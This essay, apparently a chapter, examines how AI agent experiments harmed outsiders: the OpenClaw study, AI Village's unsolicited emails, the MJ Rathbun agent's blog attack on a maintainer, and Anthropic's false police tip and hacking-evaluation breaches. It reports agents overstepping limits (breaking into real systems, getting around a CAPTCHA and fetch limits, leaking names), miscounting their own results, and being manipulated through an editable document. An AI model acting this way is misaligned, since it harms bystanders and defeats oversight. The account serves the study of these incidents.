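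Ordinary server software checks a player's account before running a command, so a Minecraft player without administrator rights who types an administrator's command gets an error message. An agent with administrator rights can remove that protection, because the player only has to talk the agent into using its rights. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. On the friends' server, any of the ten could use the owner's powers this way, as a joke or by accident.

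The agents could recognize their owner's authority when he used it. Ash had spent more than an hour promising Alex that it would leave. Then Wendler, its owner, wrote that the server was Ash's and that Ash should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash agreed at once to stay, which ended the dispute. In an unsupervised test, the owner may not be there to send such a message.

A Discord whitelist also leaves an agent's inbox open to anyone with an email address. The researchers used email both to fill the server's storage and to pose as an owner who had lost his accounts.

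In one attack, the agent changed the list of approved people. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. The document was on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the researcher could edit it at any time. The researcher added invented holidays with special rules for each, including a day on which Ash was supposed to talk other agents into shutting down. Ash refused to follow the constitution about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal, sometimes using the refusal as a guide, and eventually got Ash to comply in every case. The researcher also added a table of banned members and their alleged offences, and Ash enforced it by removing people from the server, including Shapira.

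OpenClaw is meant for one person, and its own security advice is to keep untrusted people away from channels such as Discord. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow this advice. According to OpenClaw Report's *The Premise*, an unofficial page, the software's maintainers objected that the study had tested a personal assistant in a role it was never built for, without comparing it to similar products. This is a reasonable defence of OpenClaw, but it is less reassuring for the owner of a private server. Ten friends who share an agent are also using a personal assistant as a group one, and a whitelist makes it easy to think of everyone on it as trusted.

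### What stayed on the servers and what left them

Much of the damage was limited to the people running the test. The owners lost time or computing power to the wiped mail program, overwritten memory, stray background programs and overloaded email server. The people Ash threw off the server were taking part in the study. This harm is comparable to that from the tungsten cubes in Anthropic's shop, although it would have been greater if the mailbox had held real correspondence.

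Ash posted its document about the six researchers on Moltbook as well as on Discord. Only AI agents are supposed to post on Moltbook, but Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, notes that the forum invited humans to watch. The researchers had agreed to test an agent, which is different from agreeing to be named in its public posts. Removing their names from Ash's memory could not undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read the posts.

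After Wendler asked Ash to summarize the previous day and post about it, Ash also wrote on Moltbook about the secret and its "nuclear" solution. A day later, acquaintances outside the lab told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing Shapira's password. The charge was false, since she had given Ash the password herself, and it did no obvious harm. Still, within a few days a private experiment had contributed to a false accusation on somebody else's system.

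The most serious case came after the official two weeks. Shapira posed as Wendler and told Ash that a man called Haman Harasha was trying to hurt Wendler and all Jews. She ordered Ash to warn all its email contacts and to get other agents to write about the danger on Moltbook. Ash sent the warning to its full mailing list and beyond, contacting 52 or more agents according to the label on the session log. Within minutes, participants were asking Shapira about the message. Ash failed to publish its own post on Moltbook only because the site had temporarily suspended it for an unrelated reason.

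The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther, so the message probably defamed nobody alive. If the order had named a real person, Ash would have sent a grave and false allegation to dozens of recipients, because it did not check whether the name belonged to a living person. No system limit in the experiment blocked the emails.

The agents also used services outside the chat server. When Doug taught Mira to download research papers, a public archive blocked Mira with a test meant to keep out automated visitors. Mira got the paper through an alternative address that Doug suggested. Private conversations did not stay entirely on the servers either, because the agents used hosted models, which meant that an outside company received the messages they answered. Quinn's replies about the jailed Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai repeatedly broke off with an unknown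 error, which Shapira and colleagues attribute to the model's provider.

### Invited attackers and no failure rates

Shapira and colleagues set out to find vulnerabilities, and did not estimate how common they are. They didn't document every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate what share of attacks worked. The attackers were AI researchers with time to try again, and Ash refused to follow the constitution half the time, so the result depended heavily on their patience. Ten friends on a game server would presumably try less hard, though some of the failures took very little effort to cause. Doug and Mira, for example, ran file commands for a non-owner.

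The study is also weak evidence about which model is safer. Most of the most serious failures involved Ash, which used Kimi K2.5, while the two Claude agents spotted the false owner's email and warned each other. But the researchers gave the agents different tasks and attacked Ash far more often in the cases they describe. Researchers would need to run the same attacks on both models to separate the effect of the model from that of the extra attacks.

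The corrections also call for some caution. One fixed a large error, which had turned one hour into nine days, and Bau Lab uses its *Suggestions* page to invite readers to discuss further proposed corrections against evidence from the logs. Access to the logs makes the study more useful, since outsiders can look up what an agent did instead of relying on a summary. The first preprint is the wrong version to quote on the points that have changed.

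A private laboratory exists so that people can discover such failures with little harm. The researchers used an invented man's mailbox to learn that an agent will withhold a Social Security number and then forward the email that contains it. This is a convincing defense of the experiments whose damage the owners could repair by reinstalling a program or restoring a file.

It is weaker for the posts and the mass emails. A simulated mail tool like the one in Anthropic's shop would have shown just as clearly that Ash would spread the false warning. A copy of Moltbook inside the lab could have revealed Ash's tendency to publish names, though probably not the list of "arrests", which came from an agent the lab did not run.

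## Two experiments whose agents wrote to strangers

Most of the people who had trouble with the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study had agreed to test them. The programmers who got thank-you emails from AI Village in December 2025 had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and neither had Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer whom an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked on a public blog in February 2026. The people running AI Village and MJ Rathbun stood to lose little beyond their computing fees. MJ Rathbun's operator is still anonymous, so they did not risk their reputation either.

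### AI Village before the emails

Sage, the nonprofit behind AI Digest, has run AI Village every weekday since 1 April 2025. Several agents share a group chat, and each has its own computer, an internet connection and a Google account with Gmail. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* (2026) that he and his colleagues usually set a new goal on Monday and then send one to four more messages during the week, because they want to see what the agents do alone.

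Anyone can watch the Village online, so it is not private, but it has something like a whitelist. Until August 2025, any viewer could post in the group chat, and some sent the agents on random quests. The organisers then closed the chat to viewers so that the agents' strategies would be their own, but the agents could still write to anyone.

*What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, November 2025) reported that four of the agents had tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists, to promote a puzzle game and a tool that checks who qualifies for benefits. Most of the emails contained false claims. The charity Heifer International had turned the tool down, but one agent told the others that Heifer had "validated" it, and an agent later wrote in an email that Heifer was "deploying globally". Only a few dozen emails reached anybody, because the agents had made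 up most of the addresses.

Tekofsky's article is mostly about whether the agents were lying. It treats the invented addresses as lucky, which they were, but that luck won't last once agents get better at finding real addresses.

### A week of kindness

On 22 December Binksmith gave the ten agents a seasonal goal of doing as many acts of kindness as possible by the end of the week, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. Binksmith also urged the agents to try many different things in parallel. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces Binksmith's message.

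The message did not mention email, but several agents settled on thank-you notes within minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. The next day Haiku sent 31 and Opus 12, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to 14 craft bloggers. By Christmas Day the count of "verified" acts had reached 157. AI Digest says the agents sent "hundreds" of unsolicited emails. The daily figures are approximate because they come from AI Digest's day-by-day summary, which was written by a language model and carries a warning about inaccuracies.

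The agents came to call an act "verified" once they had confirmed that Gmail had sent the message, although the goal required the recipient's appreciation. GPT-5.2 told the Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers, that no reply was needed, which was polite but made the act less likely ever to count toward the goal. AI Digest records only one clearly positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

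Opus spent about six minutes on the email to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text standard. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the process from the Village's logs. Opus found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It then typed the recipient, the subject and six paragraphs of praise over several short sessions, and sent the email. Pike was its third recipient that morning, after Anders Hejlsberg, who created the programming language C#, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python. The email ended with a notice that Pike was dealing with an AI system and that the project publishes such conversations by default.

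Pike posted on Bluesky that he could not remember when he had last been so angry, and he attacked the AI industry for its spending and its effect on the planet. Van Rossum replied only "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov asked the agents to tell the whole Village that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'".

### The organisers' explanation and new rules

Binksmith told Willison that the agents had emailed few people until recently, so the team hadn't really worked out what to do about it. The agents had email accounts because Sage wanted to see how well they could handle real tasks, such as running a merchandise shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that the team should probably have changed the instructions earlier, when the agents began writing to charities.

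On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. They stopped, and began preparing contributions to open-source software instead. Those contributions also have to be read by people, many of them volunteers. About 37 minutes after the first rule, Binksmith added a second, telling the agents not to propose or comment on code on GitHub. The agents then wrote a field guide to kindness by consent, which included a decision tree.

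By June 2026 a more general Village rule required agents to submit the recipient and the text through a "request outreach approval" tool before contacting a real person or posting on a site meant for people. The organisers approved only messages that should provide substantial value to the recipient, because they had found that agents often overestimated or ignored that value. Replies to people who wrote first were exempt, and so were messages to AI agents outside the Village.

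This limit still depends mainly on the agents following instructions. Binksmith writes that the team tells the agents to use the tool and not to go ahead after a refusal. He does not describe anything that would stop an agent from sending the message anyway. Willison at first thought that Sage should have disabled the agents' email accounts, but then realized that an agent with a browser can sign up for free webmail elsewhere.

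### The code that Shambaugh declined

MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent like those in Shapira and colleagues' study, used the channel that Binksmith closed with his second rule. It had its own GitHub account and blog. In February 2026 it submitted a pull request (a proposed code change that a maintainer has to review) to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month.

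Shambaugh closed the request for two reasons, which he gives in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026). Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human who understands it takes responsibility for it, a policy it adopted to protect its volunteers from a surge of machine-written submissions. The project had also reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up himself and spent longer writing it up for a newcomer than making the change would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

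On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it from the discussion of its code. In the opening of his first account, which Longterm Wiki preserves, Shambaugh says that the agent went through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, called the rejection discrimination, and attributed it to insecurity and fear of competition. He says it also searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

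The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. It went on submitting code to other projects.

### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously about six days later. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length, the operator calls the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts to keep it from leaking the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

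The operator supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says that nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh and that nobody read the post before it went out. (One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests a missing "not".) When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally, and left it running for six days after the attack.

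The operator had also told the agent to blog frequently, because reading a blog was more convenient than getting messages. The public blog was therefore also the operator's log of the agent's activity. A private file would have given the operator just as much information without publishing the agent's complaint about Shambaugh.

An OpenClaw agent takes its character from a text file called SOUL.md. The version the operator released describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it is right. Its single rule of conduct is: don't be an asshole, don't leak private information, and treat everything else as fair game. Shambaugh is struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. One instruction plainly prohibited the attack, but several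 next to it encouraged that kind of behavior.

### What remains unknown about human involvement

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an agent or had generated the text in an ordinary chat.

He has decent evidence for the first possibility. The agent's GitHub records show it was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and Shambaugh notes that the attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. The research and the long posts came faster than a person could have produced them. The agent's prose also reads like a language model's, while the operator's statement rambles and has spelling mistakes.

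This evidence shows more convincingly that a machine wrote the post than that nobody asked for it. The operator could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours, and a short instruction to retaliate would have left the same trace on GitHub. The released SOUL.md matches the copy on the agent's blog, apart from some missing lines at the end, but the operator could upload to that blog too. No outsider has seen the agent's private logs. Daniel Feenberg, a commenter on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. The AI Incident Database lists its deployer as unknown.

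It is also unclear who wrote the most combative lines in the file. The agent may have added them itself, and the operator claims not to know when the line about not standing down first appeared. The agent also spent time on Moltbook early on and may have picked up some of the tone there.

Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters whether the operator ordered the attack, since easy harassment on demand is as bad as an agent that attacks people unprompted. That seems right for the target, but the difference matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to run a similar test. If the operator ordered the attack, the case is mostly about a malicious person with a new tool. If the operator's account is true, someone set up an agent to fix bugs and told it to handle its own correspondence, and it publicly attacked a named volunteer.

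### Free to send, costly to receive

The operator's sandbox worked as intended. It kept the agent away from the operator's files, and no personal data appears to have leaked. But it did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still reach outsiders through its GitHub account and blog. Agents in AI Village could do the same through Gmail. Once an agent can send messages or publish, the test includes whoever receives what it writes, even if only a few people can give the agent orders.

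Sage's computing and infrastructure cost about $10,000 a month by June 2026, and one more email adds very little to that. A person who writes to a stranger has to spend time on it and usually signs the letter, so most people send few such letters and think a little about each. Opus needed six minutes, then immediately began looking for its next recipient. Its emails were signed too, but the signature "Claude Opus 4.5" led some people to blame Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

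The harm to Shambaugh was larger and harder to put a limit on. He spent hours that same day writing a reply, hoping readers would find his version too. About a quarter of the comments he saw supported the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then had to retract an article about the story because it contained invented quotations from him, which its reporter had got from an AI tool. The blogger jmason (2026) quotes Shambaugh's worry that a future employer's AI might find the attack while screening his application and treat it as true.

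Binksmith's view that the thank-you emails wasted little time is fair for any single email, which a busy programmer can delete in seconds. It is less convincing when many people run such experiments, because their agents all write to the same well-known people and popular projects, and the small burdens add up. Talk Python's *AI Contributions and Maintainer Load in Open Source* (2026) describes how AI-generated noise buried a programme that paid people to report security bugs in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool.

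### What the public learned, and who agreed to teach it

The defence of AI Village is that people should be able to see what agents do before businesses give them real work. Binksmith called it "valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals, in a reply that Hawking quotes with some sarcasm in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*. The Village has a decent record of making this possible. Its logs were open enough for Willison to trace the Pike email within a day, and Sage has since released more than a year of them to researchers. The week of kindness also showed that agents with a goal about other people's feelings ended up counting the emails they sent. *My pitch for the AI Village* concludes that such public knowledge is probably good, though it may add to the hype around AI.

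That defence is much weaker for the MJ Rathbun experiment. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Shambaugh, who did the forensic work with help from a reader. The operator has not released logs or said which models were running, so nobody can tell whether a different model or a milder SOUL.md would have behaved better.

Neither defence answers the objection that Willison raised here and later repeated about the café in Stockholm. He expected the agents to make mistakes, and objected only that nobody reviewed their emails to strangers. The notice at the bottom of the email was honest, but Pike could not decline to take part because he learned of the experiment from that email.

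Sage could have learned most of what it learned in December without sending anything to real people. A simulated mailbox, like the one in Anthropic's office shop, would have recorded the same notes to the same famous programmers. It would not have shown how angry the programmers were, and Binksmith admits that the reception was worse than his team had predicted, but a few volunteers could probably have told the team how people would react. Organising a park clean-up is harder to simulate because real people have to turn up. For goals like that, the approval tool is a reasonable compromise, since even a rejected request shows the organisers what the agent tried to send and to whom.

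## A form-filling test that sent police a false tip

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models behind AI Village's thank-you emails, also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Late on Saturday 18 July 2026, while doing a task for its maker, Anthropic, it filled in a public form about an unsolved murder and claimed to have seen someone in the area. Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other actions Claude models took on real websites that nobody at the company had intended.

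Nobody was trying to trick the model, unlike in Shapira and colleagues' study, where researchers tricked Ash. Nobody had told it to contact strangers, either. The task sounded about as harmless as any you could give an agent with a browser.

### Example tasks on random pages

Anthropic had asked the model to come up with an example of something a visitor might do on each of a set of randomly selected web pages, and then do it. On a shoe shop's page, it might sort the boots by price. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), one of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the police set up to gather tips about unsolved homicides. The obvious task there was to send a tip.

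The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." It claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" around the street named on the page, at about the right time, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reproduces the message and says the police have not disclosed which murder the tip concerned.

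The invented answer makes some sense as part of an example task. People who test web forms often type in made-up names and messages, usually on a copy of the site that nobody reads. The model did the same on the real site and submitted the form.

### What the rules left out

Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, open accounts, buy things, enter personal data or submit "anything destructive". The company concedes that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

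Sending the tip required no login or account, and it cost nothing. The witness did not exist, so the message arguably contained nobody's personal data. A model could easily take "destructive", the rule's remaining term, to mean deleting a record or cancelling somebody's order. A false witness statement can waste a detective's time or implicate the wrong person, but few people would call it destructive in that sense. To apply the rule as Anthropic presumably meant it, the model had to work out that a person might read the message and believe it.

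The rules amounted to not spending money, not signing up for anything and not breaking anything, which made them much less useful against harmful text. A ban on submitting forms would have covered this case, but it would also have ruled out many ordinary things people do on websites, since even a search box is often a form. However the rules were worded, they were only instructions to the model, and the browser could still send anything the model typed into it.

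### Ten weeks in the logs

According to the police, the tip was submitted at 11:27 p.m. Anthropic found it in its records 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. On 9 October, the police issued a statement and Anthropic published its report.

Once they knew what to look for, the police found the message in the website's tip records. The system had marked it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why it went to spam. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and put it at two months, though it was closer to twelve weeks. Police officials also met representatives of the company, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

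The long delay in discovering the tip was a predictable result of running many agents unsupervised. The tip was in the log, but nobody had a particular reason to open it. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts in July and at first concentrated on hacking exercises in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. It later expanded the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and automated filters picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That search was for incidents about as serious as the break-ins. Anthropic looked for milder cases only afterwards, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

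The number of transcripts explains the ten weeks fairly well, but not the nine days Anthropic took to tell the police after finding the tip, though it was also preparing to notify other government agencies that week. If the tip had reached a detective, that delay would have mattered more than anything the company later published.

### The page set the stakes

Claude Haiku 4.5 was not a powerful model by the standards of July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published the previous October, places it in the company's "small, fast model class". The task needed little skill anyway. The model read a page, wrote three sentences and submitted them. A similar message sent through a closed bakery's contact page would have been trivial spam.

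The incident was serious because of the page the model was working on. The model was weak and the task was easy, so a tester who judged the danger by either would have rated it very low. The test was also private in the ordinary sense, since it ran inside the company. But the model could reach other people's websites, which were chosen at random, so nobody at Anthropic had decided to run a test on a police website.

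Choosing web pages at random is not a safeguard, even though most pages are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in 10,000 has a form where a false entry could do real harm, such as a police tip line or a benefits claim. If a tester draws *n* pages independently, the chance of hitting at least one such form is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 0.1 per cent for ten pages, nearly 10 per cent for 1,000 and 63 per cent for 10,000.

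Large developers work at the upper end of that range. Anthropic runs a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times because a model does it slightly differently each time and rare behaviour appears only over many runs, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the company's report. Repetition makes a test more informative, but it also gives the agent more chances to affect an outsider. A hobbyist who tried the same task on ten pages would probably have concluded that it was safe.

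### When a model works around a limit

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, quotes this definition.

The police tip is a poor example of persistence because, as Anthropic describes the episode, the model met no obstacle. It had a task and a set of rules that didn't cover what it did.

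The report's other case about forms fits the term much better. According to Park, a model went to the real form because a practice form would not open. The Associated Press adds that a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic did not name the website, but on the same day Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one of Anthropic's models had sent the US State Department 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public form. These accounts probably describe the same incident. A department official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems.

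The model sent one of the 20 applications in May and the other 19 in August. Anthropic could have prevented the later ones if someone had noticed the first. It had already started reviewing transcripts by the time of the August applications, but was then looking mainly at hacking exercises. Reviewers can establish what an agent did by reading its logs afterwards, but here the agent repeated the mistake before anyone had read about it.

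Better instructions could well have prevented the police tip. But in the other case, the model was already supposed to stop before submitting, so a better-written rule might have made no difference.

Training is one possible explanation for persistence. Models learn many of their skills through reinforcement learning. A program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model finds a loophole in the scoring, training rewards it for using the loophole. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the model can carry the habit into other tasks. Anthropic tries to filter it out during training, but treats evaluations as an important check because a habit may appear only in a setting unlike the training tasks. This explanation is plausible in general, but it doesn't establish what caused any one of these incidents.

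Persistence is also hard to remove without making an agent less useful, because customers want an agent that tries a second website when the first is down. The agent may get the same error message whether a page has crashed or someone has deliberately closed it, but the workaround is a violation only if the page was closed deliberately. A person would often know the difference from context, or would ask, but an agent running unsupervised has nobody to ask.

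### Other people's servers, data and services

Anthropic sorts its findings into four categories, of which submitting sensitive forms is one. In the others, models did the following:

- They exploited a basic flaw in software to run commands on somebody else's server. In one case, a model needed a public tool for a scientific analysis, found that it did not work as expected, and ran its calculation on the university's server by other means.
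- They reached data behind a restriction, where a visitor was supposed to have an access token (a kind of digital pass) or pay a fee. The cases included a local government's map site and a state agency's database.
- They used web address shortening services to get around a limit in the tool that fetches web pages for them. Anthropic found this itself, and the operator of one such service, da.gd, also contacted the company.

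The models in these categories included Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, which are far more capable than Haiku and showed it in how they got past the obstacles. But their assignments, which involved searching the web, analysing data or collecting information, were as ordinary as Haiku's. Nobody had asked them to attack anything, so a tester who takes precautions only for security work would have taken none in these cases.

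Most of the cases in the report came from evaluations that deliberately ran on the live internet. A test of whether a model can find an obscure fact online is hard to reproduce offline, because a tester can't copy the whole web. Developers also compare their scores on public benchmarks, and the comparison is fair only if everyone runs the test the same way. These are respectable reasons, similar to those Kapoor and colleagues gave for open-ended tests. But running tests on the live internet also means that a university or a county government can become part of a benchmark without being told.

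### How small was the harm?

Anthropic judges that the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the break-ins during its hacking exercises. The known facts support this for the two cases with forms, since no detective pursued the tip and no official processed a visa application.

But Anthropic did little to produce that outcome in Philadelphia. The spam filter belonged to the tip website, and the police have not said what triggered it. A slightly more detailed message might have got through. Luck had also limited the damage in AI Village and in Shapira and colleagues' study. The harm was small, but another tester can't infer from it how much harm to expect.

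The overall judgement also rests on Anthropic's own account. Rijo points out that the company investigated itself and did not say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it reviewed for the report, or in what share of runs models behaved this way. Outsiders therefore can't tell how rare an event like the false tip is. Anthropic reasonably withheld the names of the affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but this makes its account harder to check. The police tip is the best documented case because the police disclosed it themselves.

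The consequences for Anthropic were larger than the harm to the police. The company briefed the White House, whose task force on advanced AI described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The task force said that AI companies must report such incidents and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that it did not say what would happen to companies that didn't comply. Testers who call an experiment low-stakes may therefore underestimate even the consequences for themselves.

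### Turning off the live internet

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches this sort of behaviour. Without a connection to the police website, an evaluation can't send it a tip, however the model interprets the word "destructive".

The company says its new monitoring tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, and the next mistake may look different. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from late August, describes an earlier safeguard, a program called a classifier that checks a model's actions as they happen. The classifier blocks attempts to probe aggressively or escape from a test environment, and steps in when a model unexpectedly gets online. Going by that description, it would probably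 have let the Philadelphia tip through, because the model was supposed to be online and used a public form in the normal way.

Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. According to Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, the company acknowledges that its alignment training, which is meant to make models act as their developers intend, is not yet sufficient for web search and computer use. It thinks some failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the boundaries of the network. But it adds that real users give vague tasks every day, so a developer can't rely on careful wording alone. This is a fair point and the best argument for testing models on vague tasks, provided those tasks can't reach a real tip line.

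With internet access suspended in its evaluations, Anthropic can't run the standard versions of some web-search benchmarks, and it may miss behaviour that appears only on real websites. The suspension also doesn't cover the company's internal use of Claude, where some of the reported cases occurred.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has restored access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), published on 5 December, says the company switched off "some live web capabilities" and narrowed access for models under evaluation. Some evaluations may be online again under tighter controls, or the article may be loosely describing the October decision. It mentions no announcement that the suspension has ended.

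## Hacking exercises that were thought to be cut off from the internet

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises against fictional ones. Anthropic knew that Claude Haiku 4.5 was online when the model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police, but the company thought the hacking exercises had no internet connection and had told the models so.

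### Why invented targets looked safe

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text, so it makes sense to give it an imaginary target. In one of Anthropic's exercises, the model played an employee attacking the internal systems of a made-up company, which had no customers whose data could leak. The exercises also ran on computers with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or its customers' data, so the risk to Anthropic seemed small too. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) acknowledges that a test containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk".

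The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking in Anthropic's products, because the filters would have stopped the exercise before it could measure the models' skill. The models kept their ordinary safety training. Anthropic writes that testing without the filters is safe only if the exercise is properly contained, so safety depended heavily on keeping the models off the internet.

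But the exercises were connected to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built them, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and a misconfiguration left it open without either company knowing.

Anthropic's prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but nothing in the system blocked access. The prompt didn't forbid anything either. It didn't list the systems in scope or say where the model could look for the hidden text, so a model that reached a real website had broken no explicit rule. The model also had reason to think the website was part of the simulation. Anthropic thinks that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems belonged to the exercise.

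### A warning from another company

Anthropic checked its records only after OpenAI reported an accident of its own. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models in a security test had escaped isolation and reached live systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion by an autonomous AI system but didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Anthropic's models found an open connection, whereas OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its models got around controls meant to keep them offline. METR investigated independently and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, rather than the one or two people first assumed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked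 Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. It had searched 141,006 runs in which a model might have got online, and the three incidents involved six of them. Reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have given about a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six.

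On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so the company running the test, the firm that built it and the affected organisation could all miss an intrusion for up to three months.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set from other runs with internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. It then ran the wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts described in the previous section. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that this search had found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The total had risen to seven runs, each with a single agent that worked for between 10 and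 34 hours.

### What the models did

Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact, according to Anthropic's July report. The fictional company in its exercise had almost the same name as a real one. In four runs, the model made no progress against its assigned target, came across the real company's website and attacked that instead. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' email addresses, collected chat histories and deleted an account. It also found accounts whose names suggested that other AI agents had been there before.

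Claude Mythos 5 affected organisations it had not targeted. To attack the fictional company, it published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get their packages. The package was available for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that routinely check new packages. Even so, the model got into one firm's live database as a result.

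One exercise automatically shut down its target machine after 24 hours, before an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 had finished. The model searched for the machine elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into a real company's systems.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, which left the exercise impossible to complete. The model recognized this and used the command for giving up, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. It also got into an outside party's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model reached its limit on how much text it could process.

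Anthropic is less worried about this incident than the others, largely because the model tried to quit. That seems fair, though the model never questioned in its written reasoning whether it had permission to attack the outside machines. In about 1 per cent of its reasoning steps, it mentioned that the machines might have nothing to do with the exercise.

Explicit permission to quit might have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic's researchers replayed the internal research model's run from the point where its target disappeared, adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model quit within four turns every time. In replays from a later point, after the model had started reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

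### Three responses to a real target

Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the website from inside the exercise. When researchers interrupted replays of the run with questions, the model said 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, the model answered every time that its actions were not permitted, though it almost never raised the question unprompted.

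Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups smelled "like the REAL internet", and that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay. But in the same passage of reasoning, it wrongly decided that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A model's training data ends some time before its release, so the correct date can look like a made-up date in the future.

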